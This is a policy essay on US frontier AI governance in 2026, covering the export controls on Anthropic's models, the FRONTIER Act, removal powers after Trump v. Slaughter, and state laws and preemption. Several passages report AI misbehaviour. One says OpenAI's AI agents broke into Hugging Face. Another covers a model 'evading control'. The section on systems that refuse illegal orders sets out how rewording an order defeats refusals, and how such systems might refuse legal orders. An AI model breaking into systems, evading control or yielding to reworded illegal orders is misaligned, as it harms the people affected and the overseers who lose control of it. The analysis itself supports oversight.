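The Center for American Progress argues that the administration's steps together created a licensing system in practice, though no single step did. They let the president decide which standards a model must meet, who gets early access and when the public can use it. After seeing what happened to Anthropic, other companies had reason to treat a request as an order. The center warns that a president could secretly make the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and exclude the Democrats, or delay a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. These abuses are hypothetical, but the framework's secrecy would make them hard to detect.

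The center says that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to consider creating a clear, temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, access to courts and perhaps a congressional override. These limits would apply "regardless of the authority used". Otherwise, officials who disliked the safeguards in a new AI law could use export controls again.

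Transformer, a publication about AI policy, acknowledged that many safety advocates had wanted something like a licensing system but called the administration's order "the worst version of one". The order was not based on formal tests or agreed thresholds, and it disrupted customers already using the model. Advocates who had asked for a power to stop dangerous models had also asked for conditions on its use, and the administration used the power without those conditions.

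Heath, writing before the June directive, offers a different explanation of why companies cooperate. His "Chokepoint State" is a government that controls access to an important good, source of money or flow of information, and uses that control to reward allies, punish enemies and set rules. The executive order would create such a chokepoint. The NSA would designate a model in secret, and the government and the developer would then choose who could use it. The order doesn't limit how long access could stay restricted to trusted partners, so the 30-day review might not lead to a public release.

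Heath suggests that large AI companies might welcome this arrangement because they would help write the rules, gain the government's endorsement and make it harder for smaller competitors to catch up. He notes that a law firm was already advising companies to approach agencies early to become trusted partners. A compulsory system might not solve the problem, because the largest companies could shape that too.

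The two explanations call for different reforms. If companies cooperate because they fear retaliation, access to courts would make it safer for them to refuse. If they cooperate because the system protects them from competitors, they may never sue, and the public would need published criteria and an agency willing to enforce them against its partners. OpenAI's unhappiness about the delay to GPT-5.6 fits the first explanation better. But a company could dislike one delay and still value a permanent advantage over smaller rivals, so Heath's explanation remains plausible for the longer term.

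### Whether technical findings changed any decision

The most useful evidence about the two lessons would be a decision that officials changed because of a test. The table compares what to expect if technical findings guided officials with what to expect if officials were mainly rewarding or punishing companies.

| Evidence | If technical findings decided | If favour or hostility decided | What happened |
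|---|---|---|---|
| Models with similar abilities | Similar restrictions | Restrictions depend on the developer | Controls on Fable 5 but not GPT-5.5; a request to limit GPT-5.6 |
| Stated reasons | Specific and consistent | Vague or changing | A jailbreak, but also a need to strengthen government systems |
| New test results | A change soon afterwards | Little change without concessions | Release after both new tests and new promises |

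The lifting of the controls on Fable 5 is the best candidate for such a decision. Anthropic improved its safeguards, CAISI tested them and the government then lifted the controls. But Lutnick emphasised Anthropic's promises, and the government kept the controls in place for more than two weeks after the company said that other models had the same abilities. Rozenshtein also noted early on that both sides wanted a quick settlement.

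A release that would probably have happened anyway is weak evidence that tests mattered. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the findings influenced the government. A release after favourable tests was perhaps 80% likely if they did, and still perhaps 50% likely if they did not, because both sides wanted the dispute to end. Seeing the release should raise the observer's confidence that the findings mattered to only about 62%.

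The official's comment about strengthening government systems suggests another explanation. The government may have been delaying both models while it repaired its own systems, regardless of the jailbreak test results or which company made the model. The executive order gave agencies until 2 July to prioritise the defence of federal computers. The administration lifted the controls on Fable 5 two days before that deadline and approved the wider release of GPT-5.6 six days after it. These dates are only circumstantial evidence, but if this explanation is correct, more engineers to fix government software might have shortened the restrictions more than additional model testers.

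Congress could help settle the matter by obtaining the June order, the Amazon report and CAISI's results, with their dates. If officials received the comparison with other models before they sent the order, a lack of expertise was not the main problem. If they received it afterwards and then began to relax the controls, the case for a standing group of testers is much stronger. Later decisions could give clearer evidence, especially if CAISI's findings led the administration to approve a model from a company it disliked or delay one from a company it favoured.

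## Tying capacity to a purpose

Advocates can also try to control what an agency's capacity is used for and who directs it. Legislators usually do this with narrow duties, published criteria, court review, expiry dates and protection from dismissal. The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House in July 2026, would apply most of these to frontier AI. The bill has not become law, but its text is specific enough to compare with how the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June.

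### Narrow duties and published findings

A narrow duty limits a power to a stated danger. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a frontier model only if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) defines this as a risk that the model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve help with a weapon of mass destruction or a cyber weapon, serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. One of Patel's fears was that officials would use vaguer laws against a model that criticised the president's tariffs, but they could hardly apply this definition to it.

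But precise definitions go out of date, as SB 1047's cost limit did. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and lets officials raise that threshold but not lower it. A sympathetic regulator therefore could not extend the law to smaller models that had become just as dangerous, while a hostile one could exempt companies by raising the threshold. The hostile regulator would still have to argue that the law reached the developers who posed catastrophic risks. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, supports the bill but wants officials to be able to lower the threshold too.

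Officials can also get around the limits on a narrow power by using a different one. The bill therefore makes its emergency procedure the "exclusive means" by which anyone in the federal government, including the president, may restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any such restriction imposed in another way. But the clause applies only when that risk is a substantial part of the reason for the restriction. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about contract terms, so the clause would probably not have stopped the Pentagon from blacklisting the company. In June, officials could have avoided the clause by relying on the need to strengthen the government's own computer systems, a reason one of them gave Axios.

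Published criteria and findings let outsiders check whether officials treat similar models alike. The bill requires the Secretary to give the factual basis for a final order and the conditions for lifting it. If the Secretary has published methods for assessing the danger, a technical assessment using them must accompany the finding. This gives the Secretary a reason not to publish any methods, since the requirement would then not apply. Officials could also redact an order on national security grounds, but they would have to describe and justify what they removed.

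Publication has drawbacks for honest governments too. Companies can train models to pass a published test without making them safer, and detailed findings can help attackers. Companies can also meet a duty to publish without revealing much. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, complains that Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's transparency law by publishing only a cursory account of how it handles risk. Bullock wants the federal government to set minimum standards for such documents, which would require officials who can tell a serious safety plan from a cursory one.

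### Expiry dates and court review

The controls on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could have imposed similar restrictions with a provisional order, which requires only a preliminary determination of danger and lasts up to 45 days. Anthropic would have had ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have had 30 days from receiving the request to decide the case. The Secretary would have had to show Anthropic the information behind the order and prove that it was justified, but could have chosen the hearing officer.

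Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it. The bill also requires publication of final orders but not provisional ones. An 18-day order could therefore still have ended without a court ruling on it or the public reading it. The main improvements would have been giving Anthropic written reasons and Congress a copy within three days. Congress could then have asked why officials were restricting one model when, according to Anthropic, others had the same abilities.

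A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it repeatedly, with a new finding each time. A company could thus face restrictions for 135 days before the first renewal. Expiry dates help end orders that officials have forgotten or no longer care to defend, but they do little to constrain a Secretary who is willing to sign another finding.

Court review depends on someone being willing to sue. A company that needs government contracts may prefer to negotiate, as Anthropic did over its models in June. The bill gives developers the right to challenge unauthorised restrictions, but this would not help a member of the public who suspected that officials had been lenient with a favoured company. Courts can also delay useful safety orders, so the bill requires judges to work quickly and keeps an order in force during a case unless the court decides otherwise. Advocates who fear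 loss of control have reason to accept 45 days without court review, because a dangerous model might cause harm before a hearing. But 45 days is also long enough to damage a company badly, which is a concern for those who fear political abuse.

Expiry dates work better for an agency's powers than for its staff. If Congress voted every three years on whether to renew a testing centre, and each vote had an 80% chance of passing, the centre would have about an even chance of surviving the first three votes. Good engineers might leave well before a vote. A permanent centre with emergency powers that expire would avoid this problem, although a hostile administration could still deprive it of funding.

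### The president's power to dismiss

*Insulation* means rules that shield an agency from the politicians in office, such as fixed terms, protected budgets and detailed statutes. For most of the past century, Congress could create commissions of experts with staggered terms and forbid the president to fire commissioners without cause. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935 (Venable, *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor and Permits At-Will Removal of FTC Commissioners*, 2026).

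On 29 June 2026 the court overruled that decision, six to three, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The president had removed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, although the law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. According to Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency*, Chief Justice John Roberts held that Congress may not stop the president from dismissing at will the heads of agencies that exercise executive power. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the majority had turned a duty to execute the laws into "a license to act in defiance of those very laws", as quoted in NOTUS's *Supreme Court Expands Trump’s Power Over Independent Agencies*.

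The ruling left some exceptions, since Roberts accepted that some offices Congress creates do not have executive power and gave the federal courts and the Federal Reserve as examples (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026). In a companion case, the court did not let Trump fire a Federal Reserve official (National Constitution Center, *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*). An AI commission that could block a model would almost certainly exercise executive power, so Congress could not protect its members from being fired by the president. A body that only tested models and published results would have a better argument for an exception, but Roberts's examples do little to support it.

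Congress could instead put some testers in GAO, its own audit office, which does not answer to the president. GAO could report that a model was dangerous or that officials had ignored a test, but it could not order a company to withdraw the model.

Insulation protects an agency from hostile presidents, but it also slows sympathetic ones. Suppose a commission has five members and one term ends each year. A president who inherits five opponents and cannot dismiss them gets a majority only in the third year of a four-year term. The agency supporters Moe describes accepted such delays because they expected to lose power, but advocates who distrust the present administration hope for a change of government. If Congress created an AI commission in 2027, Trump would choose its first members. After *Slaughter*, his successor could replace them in January 2029, whereas protected fixed terms might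 have kept them in office during some of the most important decisions about AI.

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the rules and license auditors. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a July forum post, points out that the Commerce Secretary would appoint this official alone, whereas the Senate confirms the department's other under secretaries. Requiring confirmation for this post too would let senators reject someone unqualified or openly hostile to the job. But an administration can leave the post to an acting official, as it has at CAISSI, and the Secretary could ignore even a confirmed Under Secretary's advice on emergency orders.

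### What needs an act of Congress

A president can arrange voluntary tests, reorganise agencies and use powers that existing laws provide. Only Congress can create a general licensing system for AI, with a duty to submit models and penalties for refusing. The leading companies disagree about how far such a law should go. In June OpenAI proposed compulsory evaluations by the federal testing centre, but did not want the centre to "approve or block deployments", according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Eight days later Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

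Stretching old laws to cover AI invites legal challenges. The Biden administration based its proposed reporting rule on the Defense Production Act, and some conservatives disputed that basis, as Winter and Bullock recount. Bullock adds that courts have recently been sceptical of agencies that read broad powers into unclear laws. This restrains a hostile administration, but it would also restrain a sympathetic one that tried to build a safety system without Congress.

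Congress must also provide the money. Because executive orders are easy to revoke, only a statute could bind the president with something like the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause. This is awkward for advocates, because the president it restrains would have to sign it.

### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

Winter and Bullock propose that governments use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders. This is the one measure on their list that directly addresses the fear of a ruler replacing reluctant soldiers and officials with obedient machines. It would work only if the systems could recognise an illegal order.

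An AI system would often have to judge legality from facts supplied by the person giving the order. An official could call a critic a terrorist, attach a legal opinion approving surveillance, or divide an illegal operation into steps that each looked harmless. A legislature loyal to the ruler could also make the operation legal. Human officials face the same tricks, but they may know more about the circumstances and can compare information with colleagues.

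An official could also get around a refusal by rewording the order and trying again. If a system refuses an illegal order 95% of the time, and the official tries 20 wordings with independent results, there is a 64% chance that the system will obey at least once. It would help if the system reported the first refusal to an inspector outside the chain of command, provided the official could not switch off the reports. Inspectors would also need to test the version in use, because an agency could retrain a system after it passed.

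The main drawback of AI systems that refuse illegal orders is that they could refuse legal ones by mistake. Such a mistake could delay the response to a cyberattack, so agencies would want a way to override refusals, and a hostile government could use the same override. Bans on particular uses require less legal judgement from the AI system. In June Senator Elissa Slotkin introduced a bill to stop the Defense Department from using AI to spy on Americans or launch nuclear weapons, according to Transformer. Inspectors could check compliance with such a ban without first deciding whether an AI system could interpret constitutional law.

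### Capacity outside Washington

Advocates can also support institutions that the president does not direct. The UK AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget, or roughly ten times by Winter and Bullock's estimate. Under both Rishi Sunak and Keir Starmer, the British government has measured its progress partly by how many researchers it hires from frontier companies. When companies cooperate, the institute can test American models. It can also share its results and run joint evaluations with its American counterpart. If Washington dismissed all of CAISI's staff, the British institute would still have skilled staff of its own. But it cannot compel an American company to provide a model, and the White House's unpublished framework may discourage companies from doing so. Britain's government can change too, so supporting its institute spreads the political risk but does not remove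 it.

The European Union has more legal power. Its AI Act applies to companies that offer models in Europe, including American ones, and the European AI Office has considerable discretion over which models count as posing "systemic risk". The accompanying code of practice requires companies to write detailed safety frameworks and reports on individual models, some of which go to the office. The European Commission has appointed a 60-member scientific panel to support enforcement, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

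These rules can produce information that the US government has not asked for. However, most frontier developers work in the United States, which Winter and Bullock expect to limit what Europe can learn about the most advanced models. A company could also keep a model out of Europe and continue using it at home. The AI Office struggles to hire experts, partly because of slow procedures and pressure to balance nationalities. Since August 2026, whistleblowers have been protected when they report breaches of the AI Act, but generally not when they report a danger that breaks no EU law.

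American states are closer to the companies. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require frontier developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks, and Illinois has added independent audits. These laws apply regardless of who is president, and Congress has given them some protection. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

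States lack the federal government's technical staff and its ability to handle secret information. Illinois's law requires auditors to be competent and follow accepted standards, but Bullock points out that the law gives no agency explicit power to define those standards. Because companies pay their own auditors, he expects auditors to compete by being lenient. New York gave its financial regulator some power to write rules, but he doubts the regulator could oversee California's software companies as rigorously as the Commerce Department could.

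States can also sue. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over a July attack in which the company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. A lawsuit can force a company to disclose documents and can make carelessness expensive, even if federal officials would rather do nothing. But California filed this one four months after the attack, and litigation is a poor way to find out that an unreleased model is dangerous.

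The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general receive companies' safety reports and sue for penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would also let the US attorney general suspend a state's case by filing a federal one over the same violations. A Justice Department that wanted to protect a company could file its own case and pursue it slowly.

Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research are even further from the president's control. He cannot dismiss their staff, and they can work with British, European or state officials. But they usually depend on the companies for access, and they cannot stop a release. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed auditors, called independent verification organisations, a right of access to the largest developers' records and systems. At least every six months, these auditors would judge whether a company's precautions were adequate. They would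 have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary.

Even this private system would depend on federal capacity. The largest developers would not have to hire an auditor until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one, so an Under Secretary who licensed nobody could postpone the audits indefinitely. Winter and Bullock note that earlier proposals for private regulation, including one by the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic, also rely on a competent government office to oversee the private regulators.

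### Trading state laws for federal capacity

Advocates faced a choice between state laws and federal capacity in June 2026, when Obernolte and Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have written the federal testing centre into law, given it $100 million a year and let it regulate auditors. In return, it would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models.

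Obernolte and Trahan presented this override, known as *preemption*, as a narrow one. Bullock thought courts would read it more broadly. The Supreme Court had earlier struck down California's ban on selling meat from inhumanely treated pigs because in practice the ban regulated slaughterhouses, which federal law did not allow. Courts might similarly strike down a state law on the use of chatbots if companies could obey it only by changing how they trained their models. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but "net-negative" as written.

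Safety groups divided over the draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI opposed it, while some advocates thought the federal capacity was worth the price. Seven weeks later, the FRONTIER Act offered a different bargain:

| | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing centre | $100 million a year and power to make rules | Not mentioned |
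| Office in charge | The testing centre | A new Under Secretary, with no budget or special hiring powers |
| State laws overridden | Those specifically regulating AI development | Those on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports |
| Length of the override | Three years | No end date |

The new bill addressed many of the objections to preemption but dropped the funding for capacity. Bullock now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Nathan Calvin of the safety group Encode considered it "meaningfully better" than the draft, according to King. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed the government's new power to halt a model but objected that states would lose their powers immediately, while the federal audits would take years to set up. A hostile or understaffed federal office could make that gap permanent.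 Congress could close the gap by keeping state audit laws in force until federal auditors started work.

Groups that expect dangerous AI soon, or think only a national government can handle it, are the most likely to support a revised bargain, especially if it restores the centre's funding. Groups that have worked mainly through state legislatures, or in alliance with child-safety campaigners and unions, are more likely to oppose it. Advocates who fear domination by the federal government have another reason to object, because preemption would weaken the states as a check on Washington. They might still value the exclusivity clause, which no state could enact.

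In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues that the groups that opposed the draft were betting on better offers later and on a broad alliance whose members would never trade state laws for a narrow safety bill. ARI ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht liked the draft and worries that such campaigns will discourage other politicians from proposing compromises. The FRONTIER Act's narrower preemption partly supports the bet on better offers, but safety groups cannot take all the credit, because more than 200 state legislators had also objected to the draft.

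Leicht advises employees of AI companies who may soon become rich when their employers go public. He wants them to fund many separate organisations with different politics and strategies, and to announce their interests early so that these organisations have time to hire experienced people. He warns that concentrated spending attracts opposition. In a New York primary, a pro-safety network spent heavily to support Alex Bores, who favours AI safety, and its opponents spent heavily against him. Bores lost to the man who had been the favourite from the start.

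If five groups each have an independent 20% chance of getting a good law passed, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If all five follow the same plan, that chance may be only 20%. The advantage disappears if the groups defeat one another's bills, and Leicht accepts that his approach would produce more conflict among advocates. Different aims would be easier to combine, with one group seeking money for testers while another campaigns for limits on surveillance.

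Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027, which changes who can make these bargains. In June, according to Transformer, House Democrats were reluctant to give Republicans a success before the elections. That reason for delay no longer applies. Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters supported limits on AI and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them.

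The new majority will have to start again with most AI legislation, because unfinished bills expire with the old Congress. Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand the June order and the secret framework without Trump's approval. New laws will still need his signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses, and most will need 60 votes in the Senate. In June the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios (*What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI*, 2026).

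Spending bills give Congress more leverage, because the president needs them to keep the government running. Democrats could offer CAISI more money on condition that it publish its methods and send its original findings to Congress. The administration might classify the findings or refuse to spend the money, and any new testers would work for Trump's officials until January 2029. But waiting for another president would mean going at least two more years without those testers.
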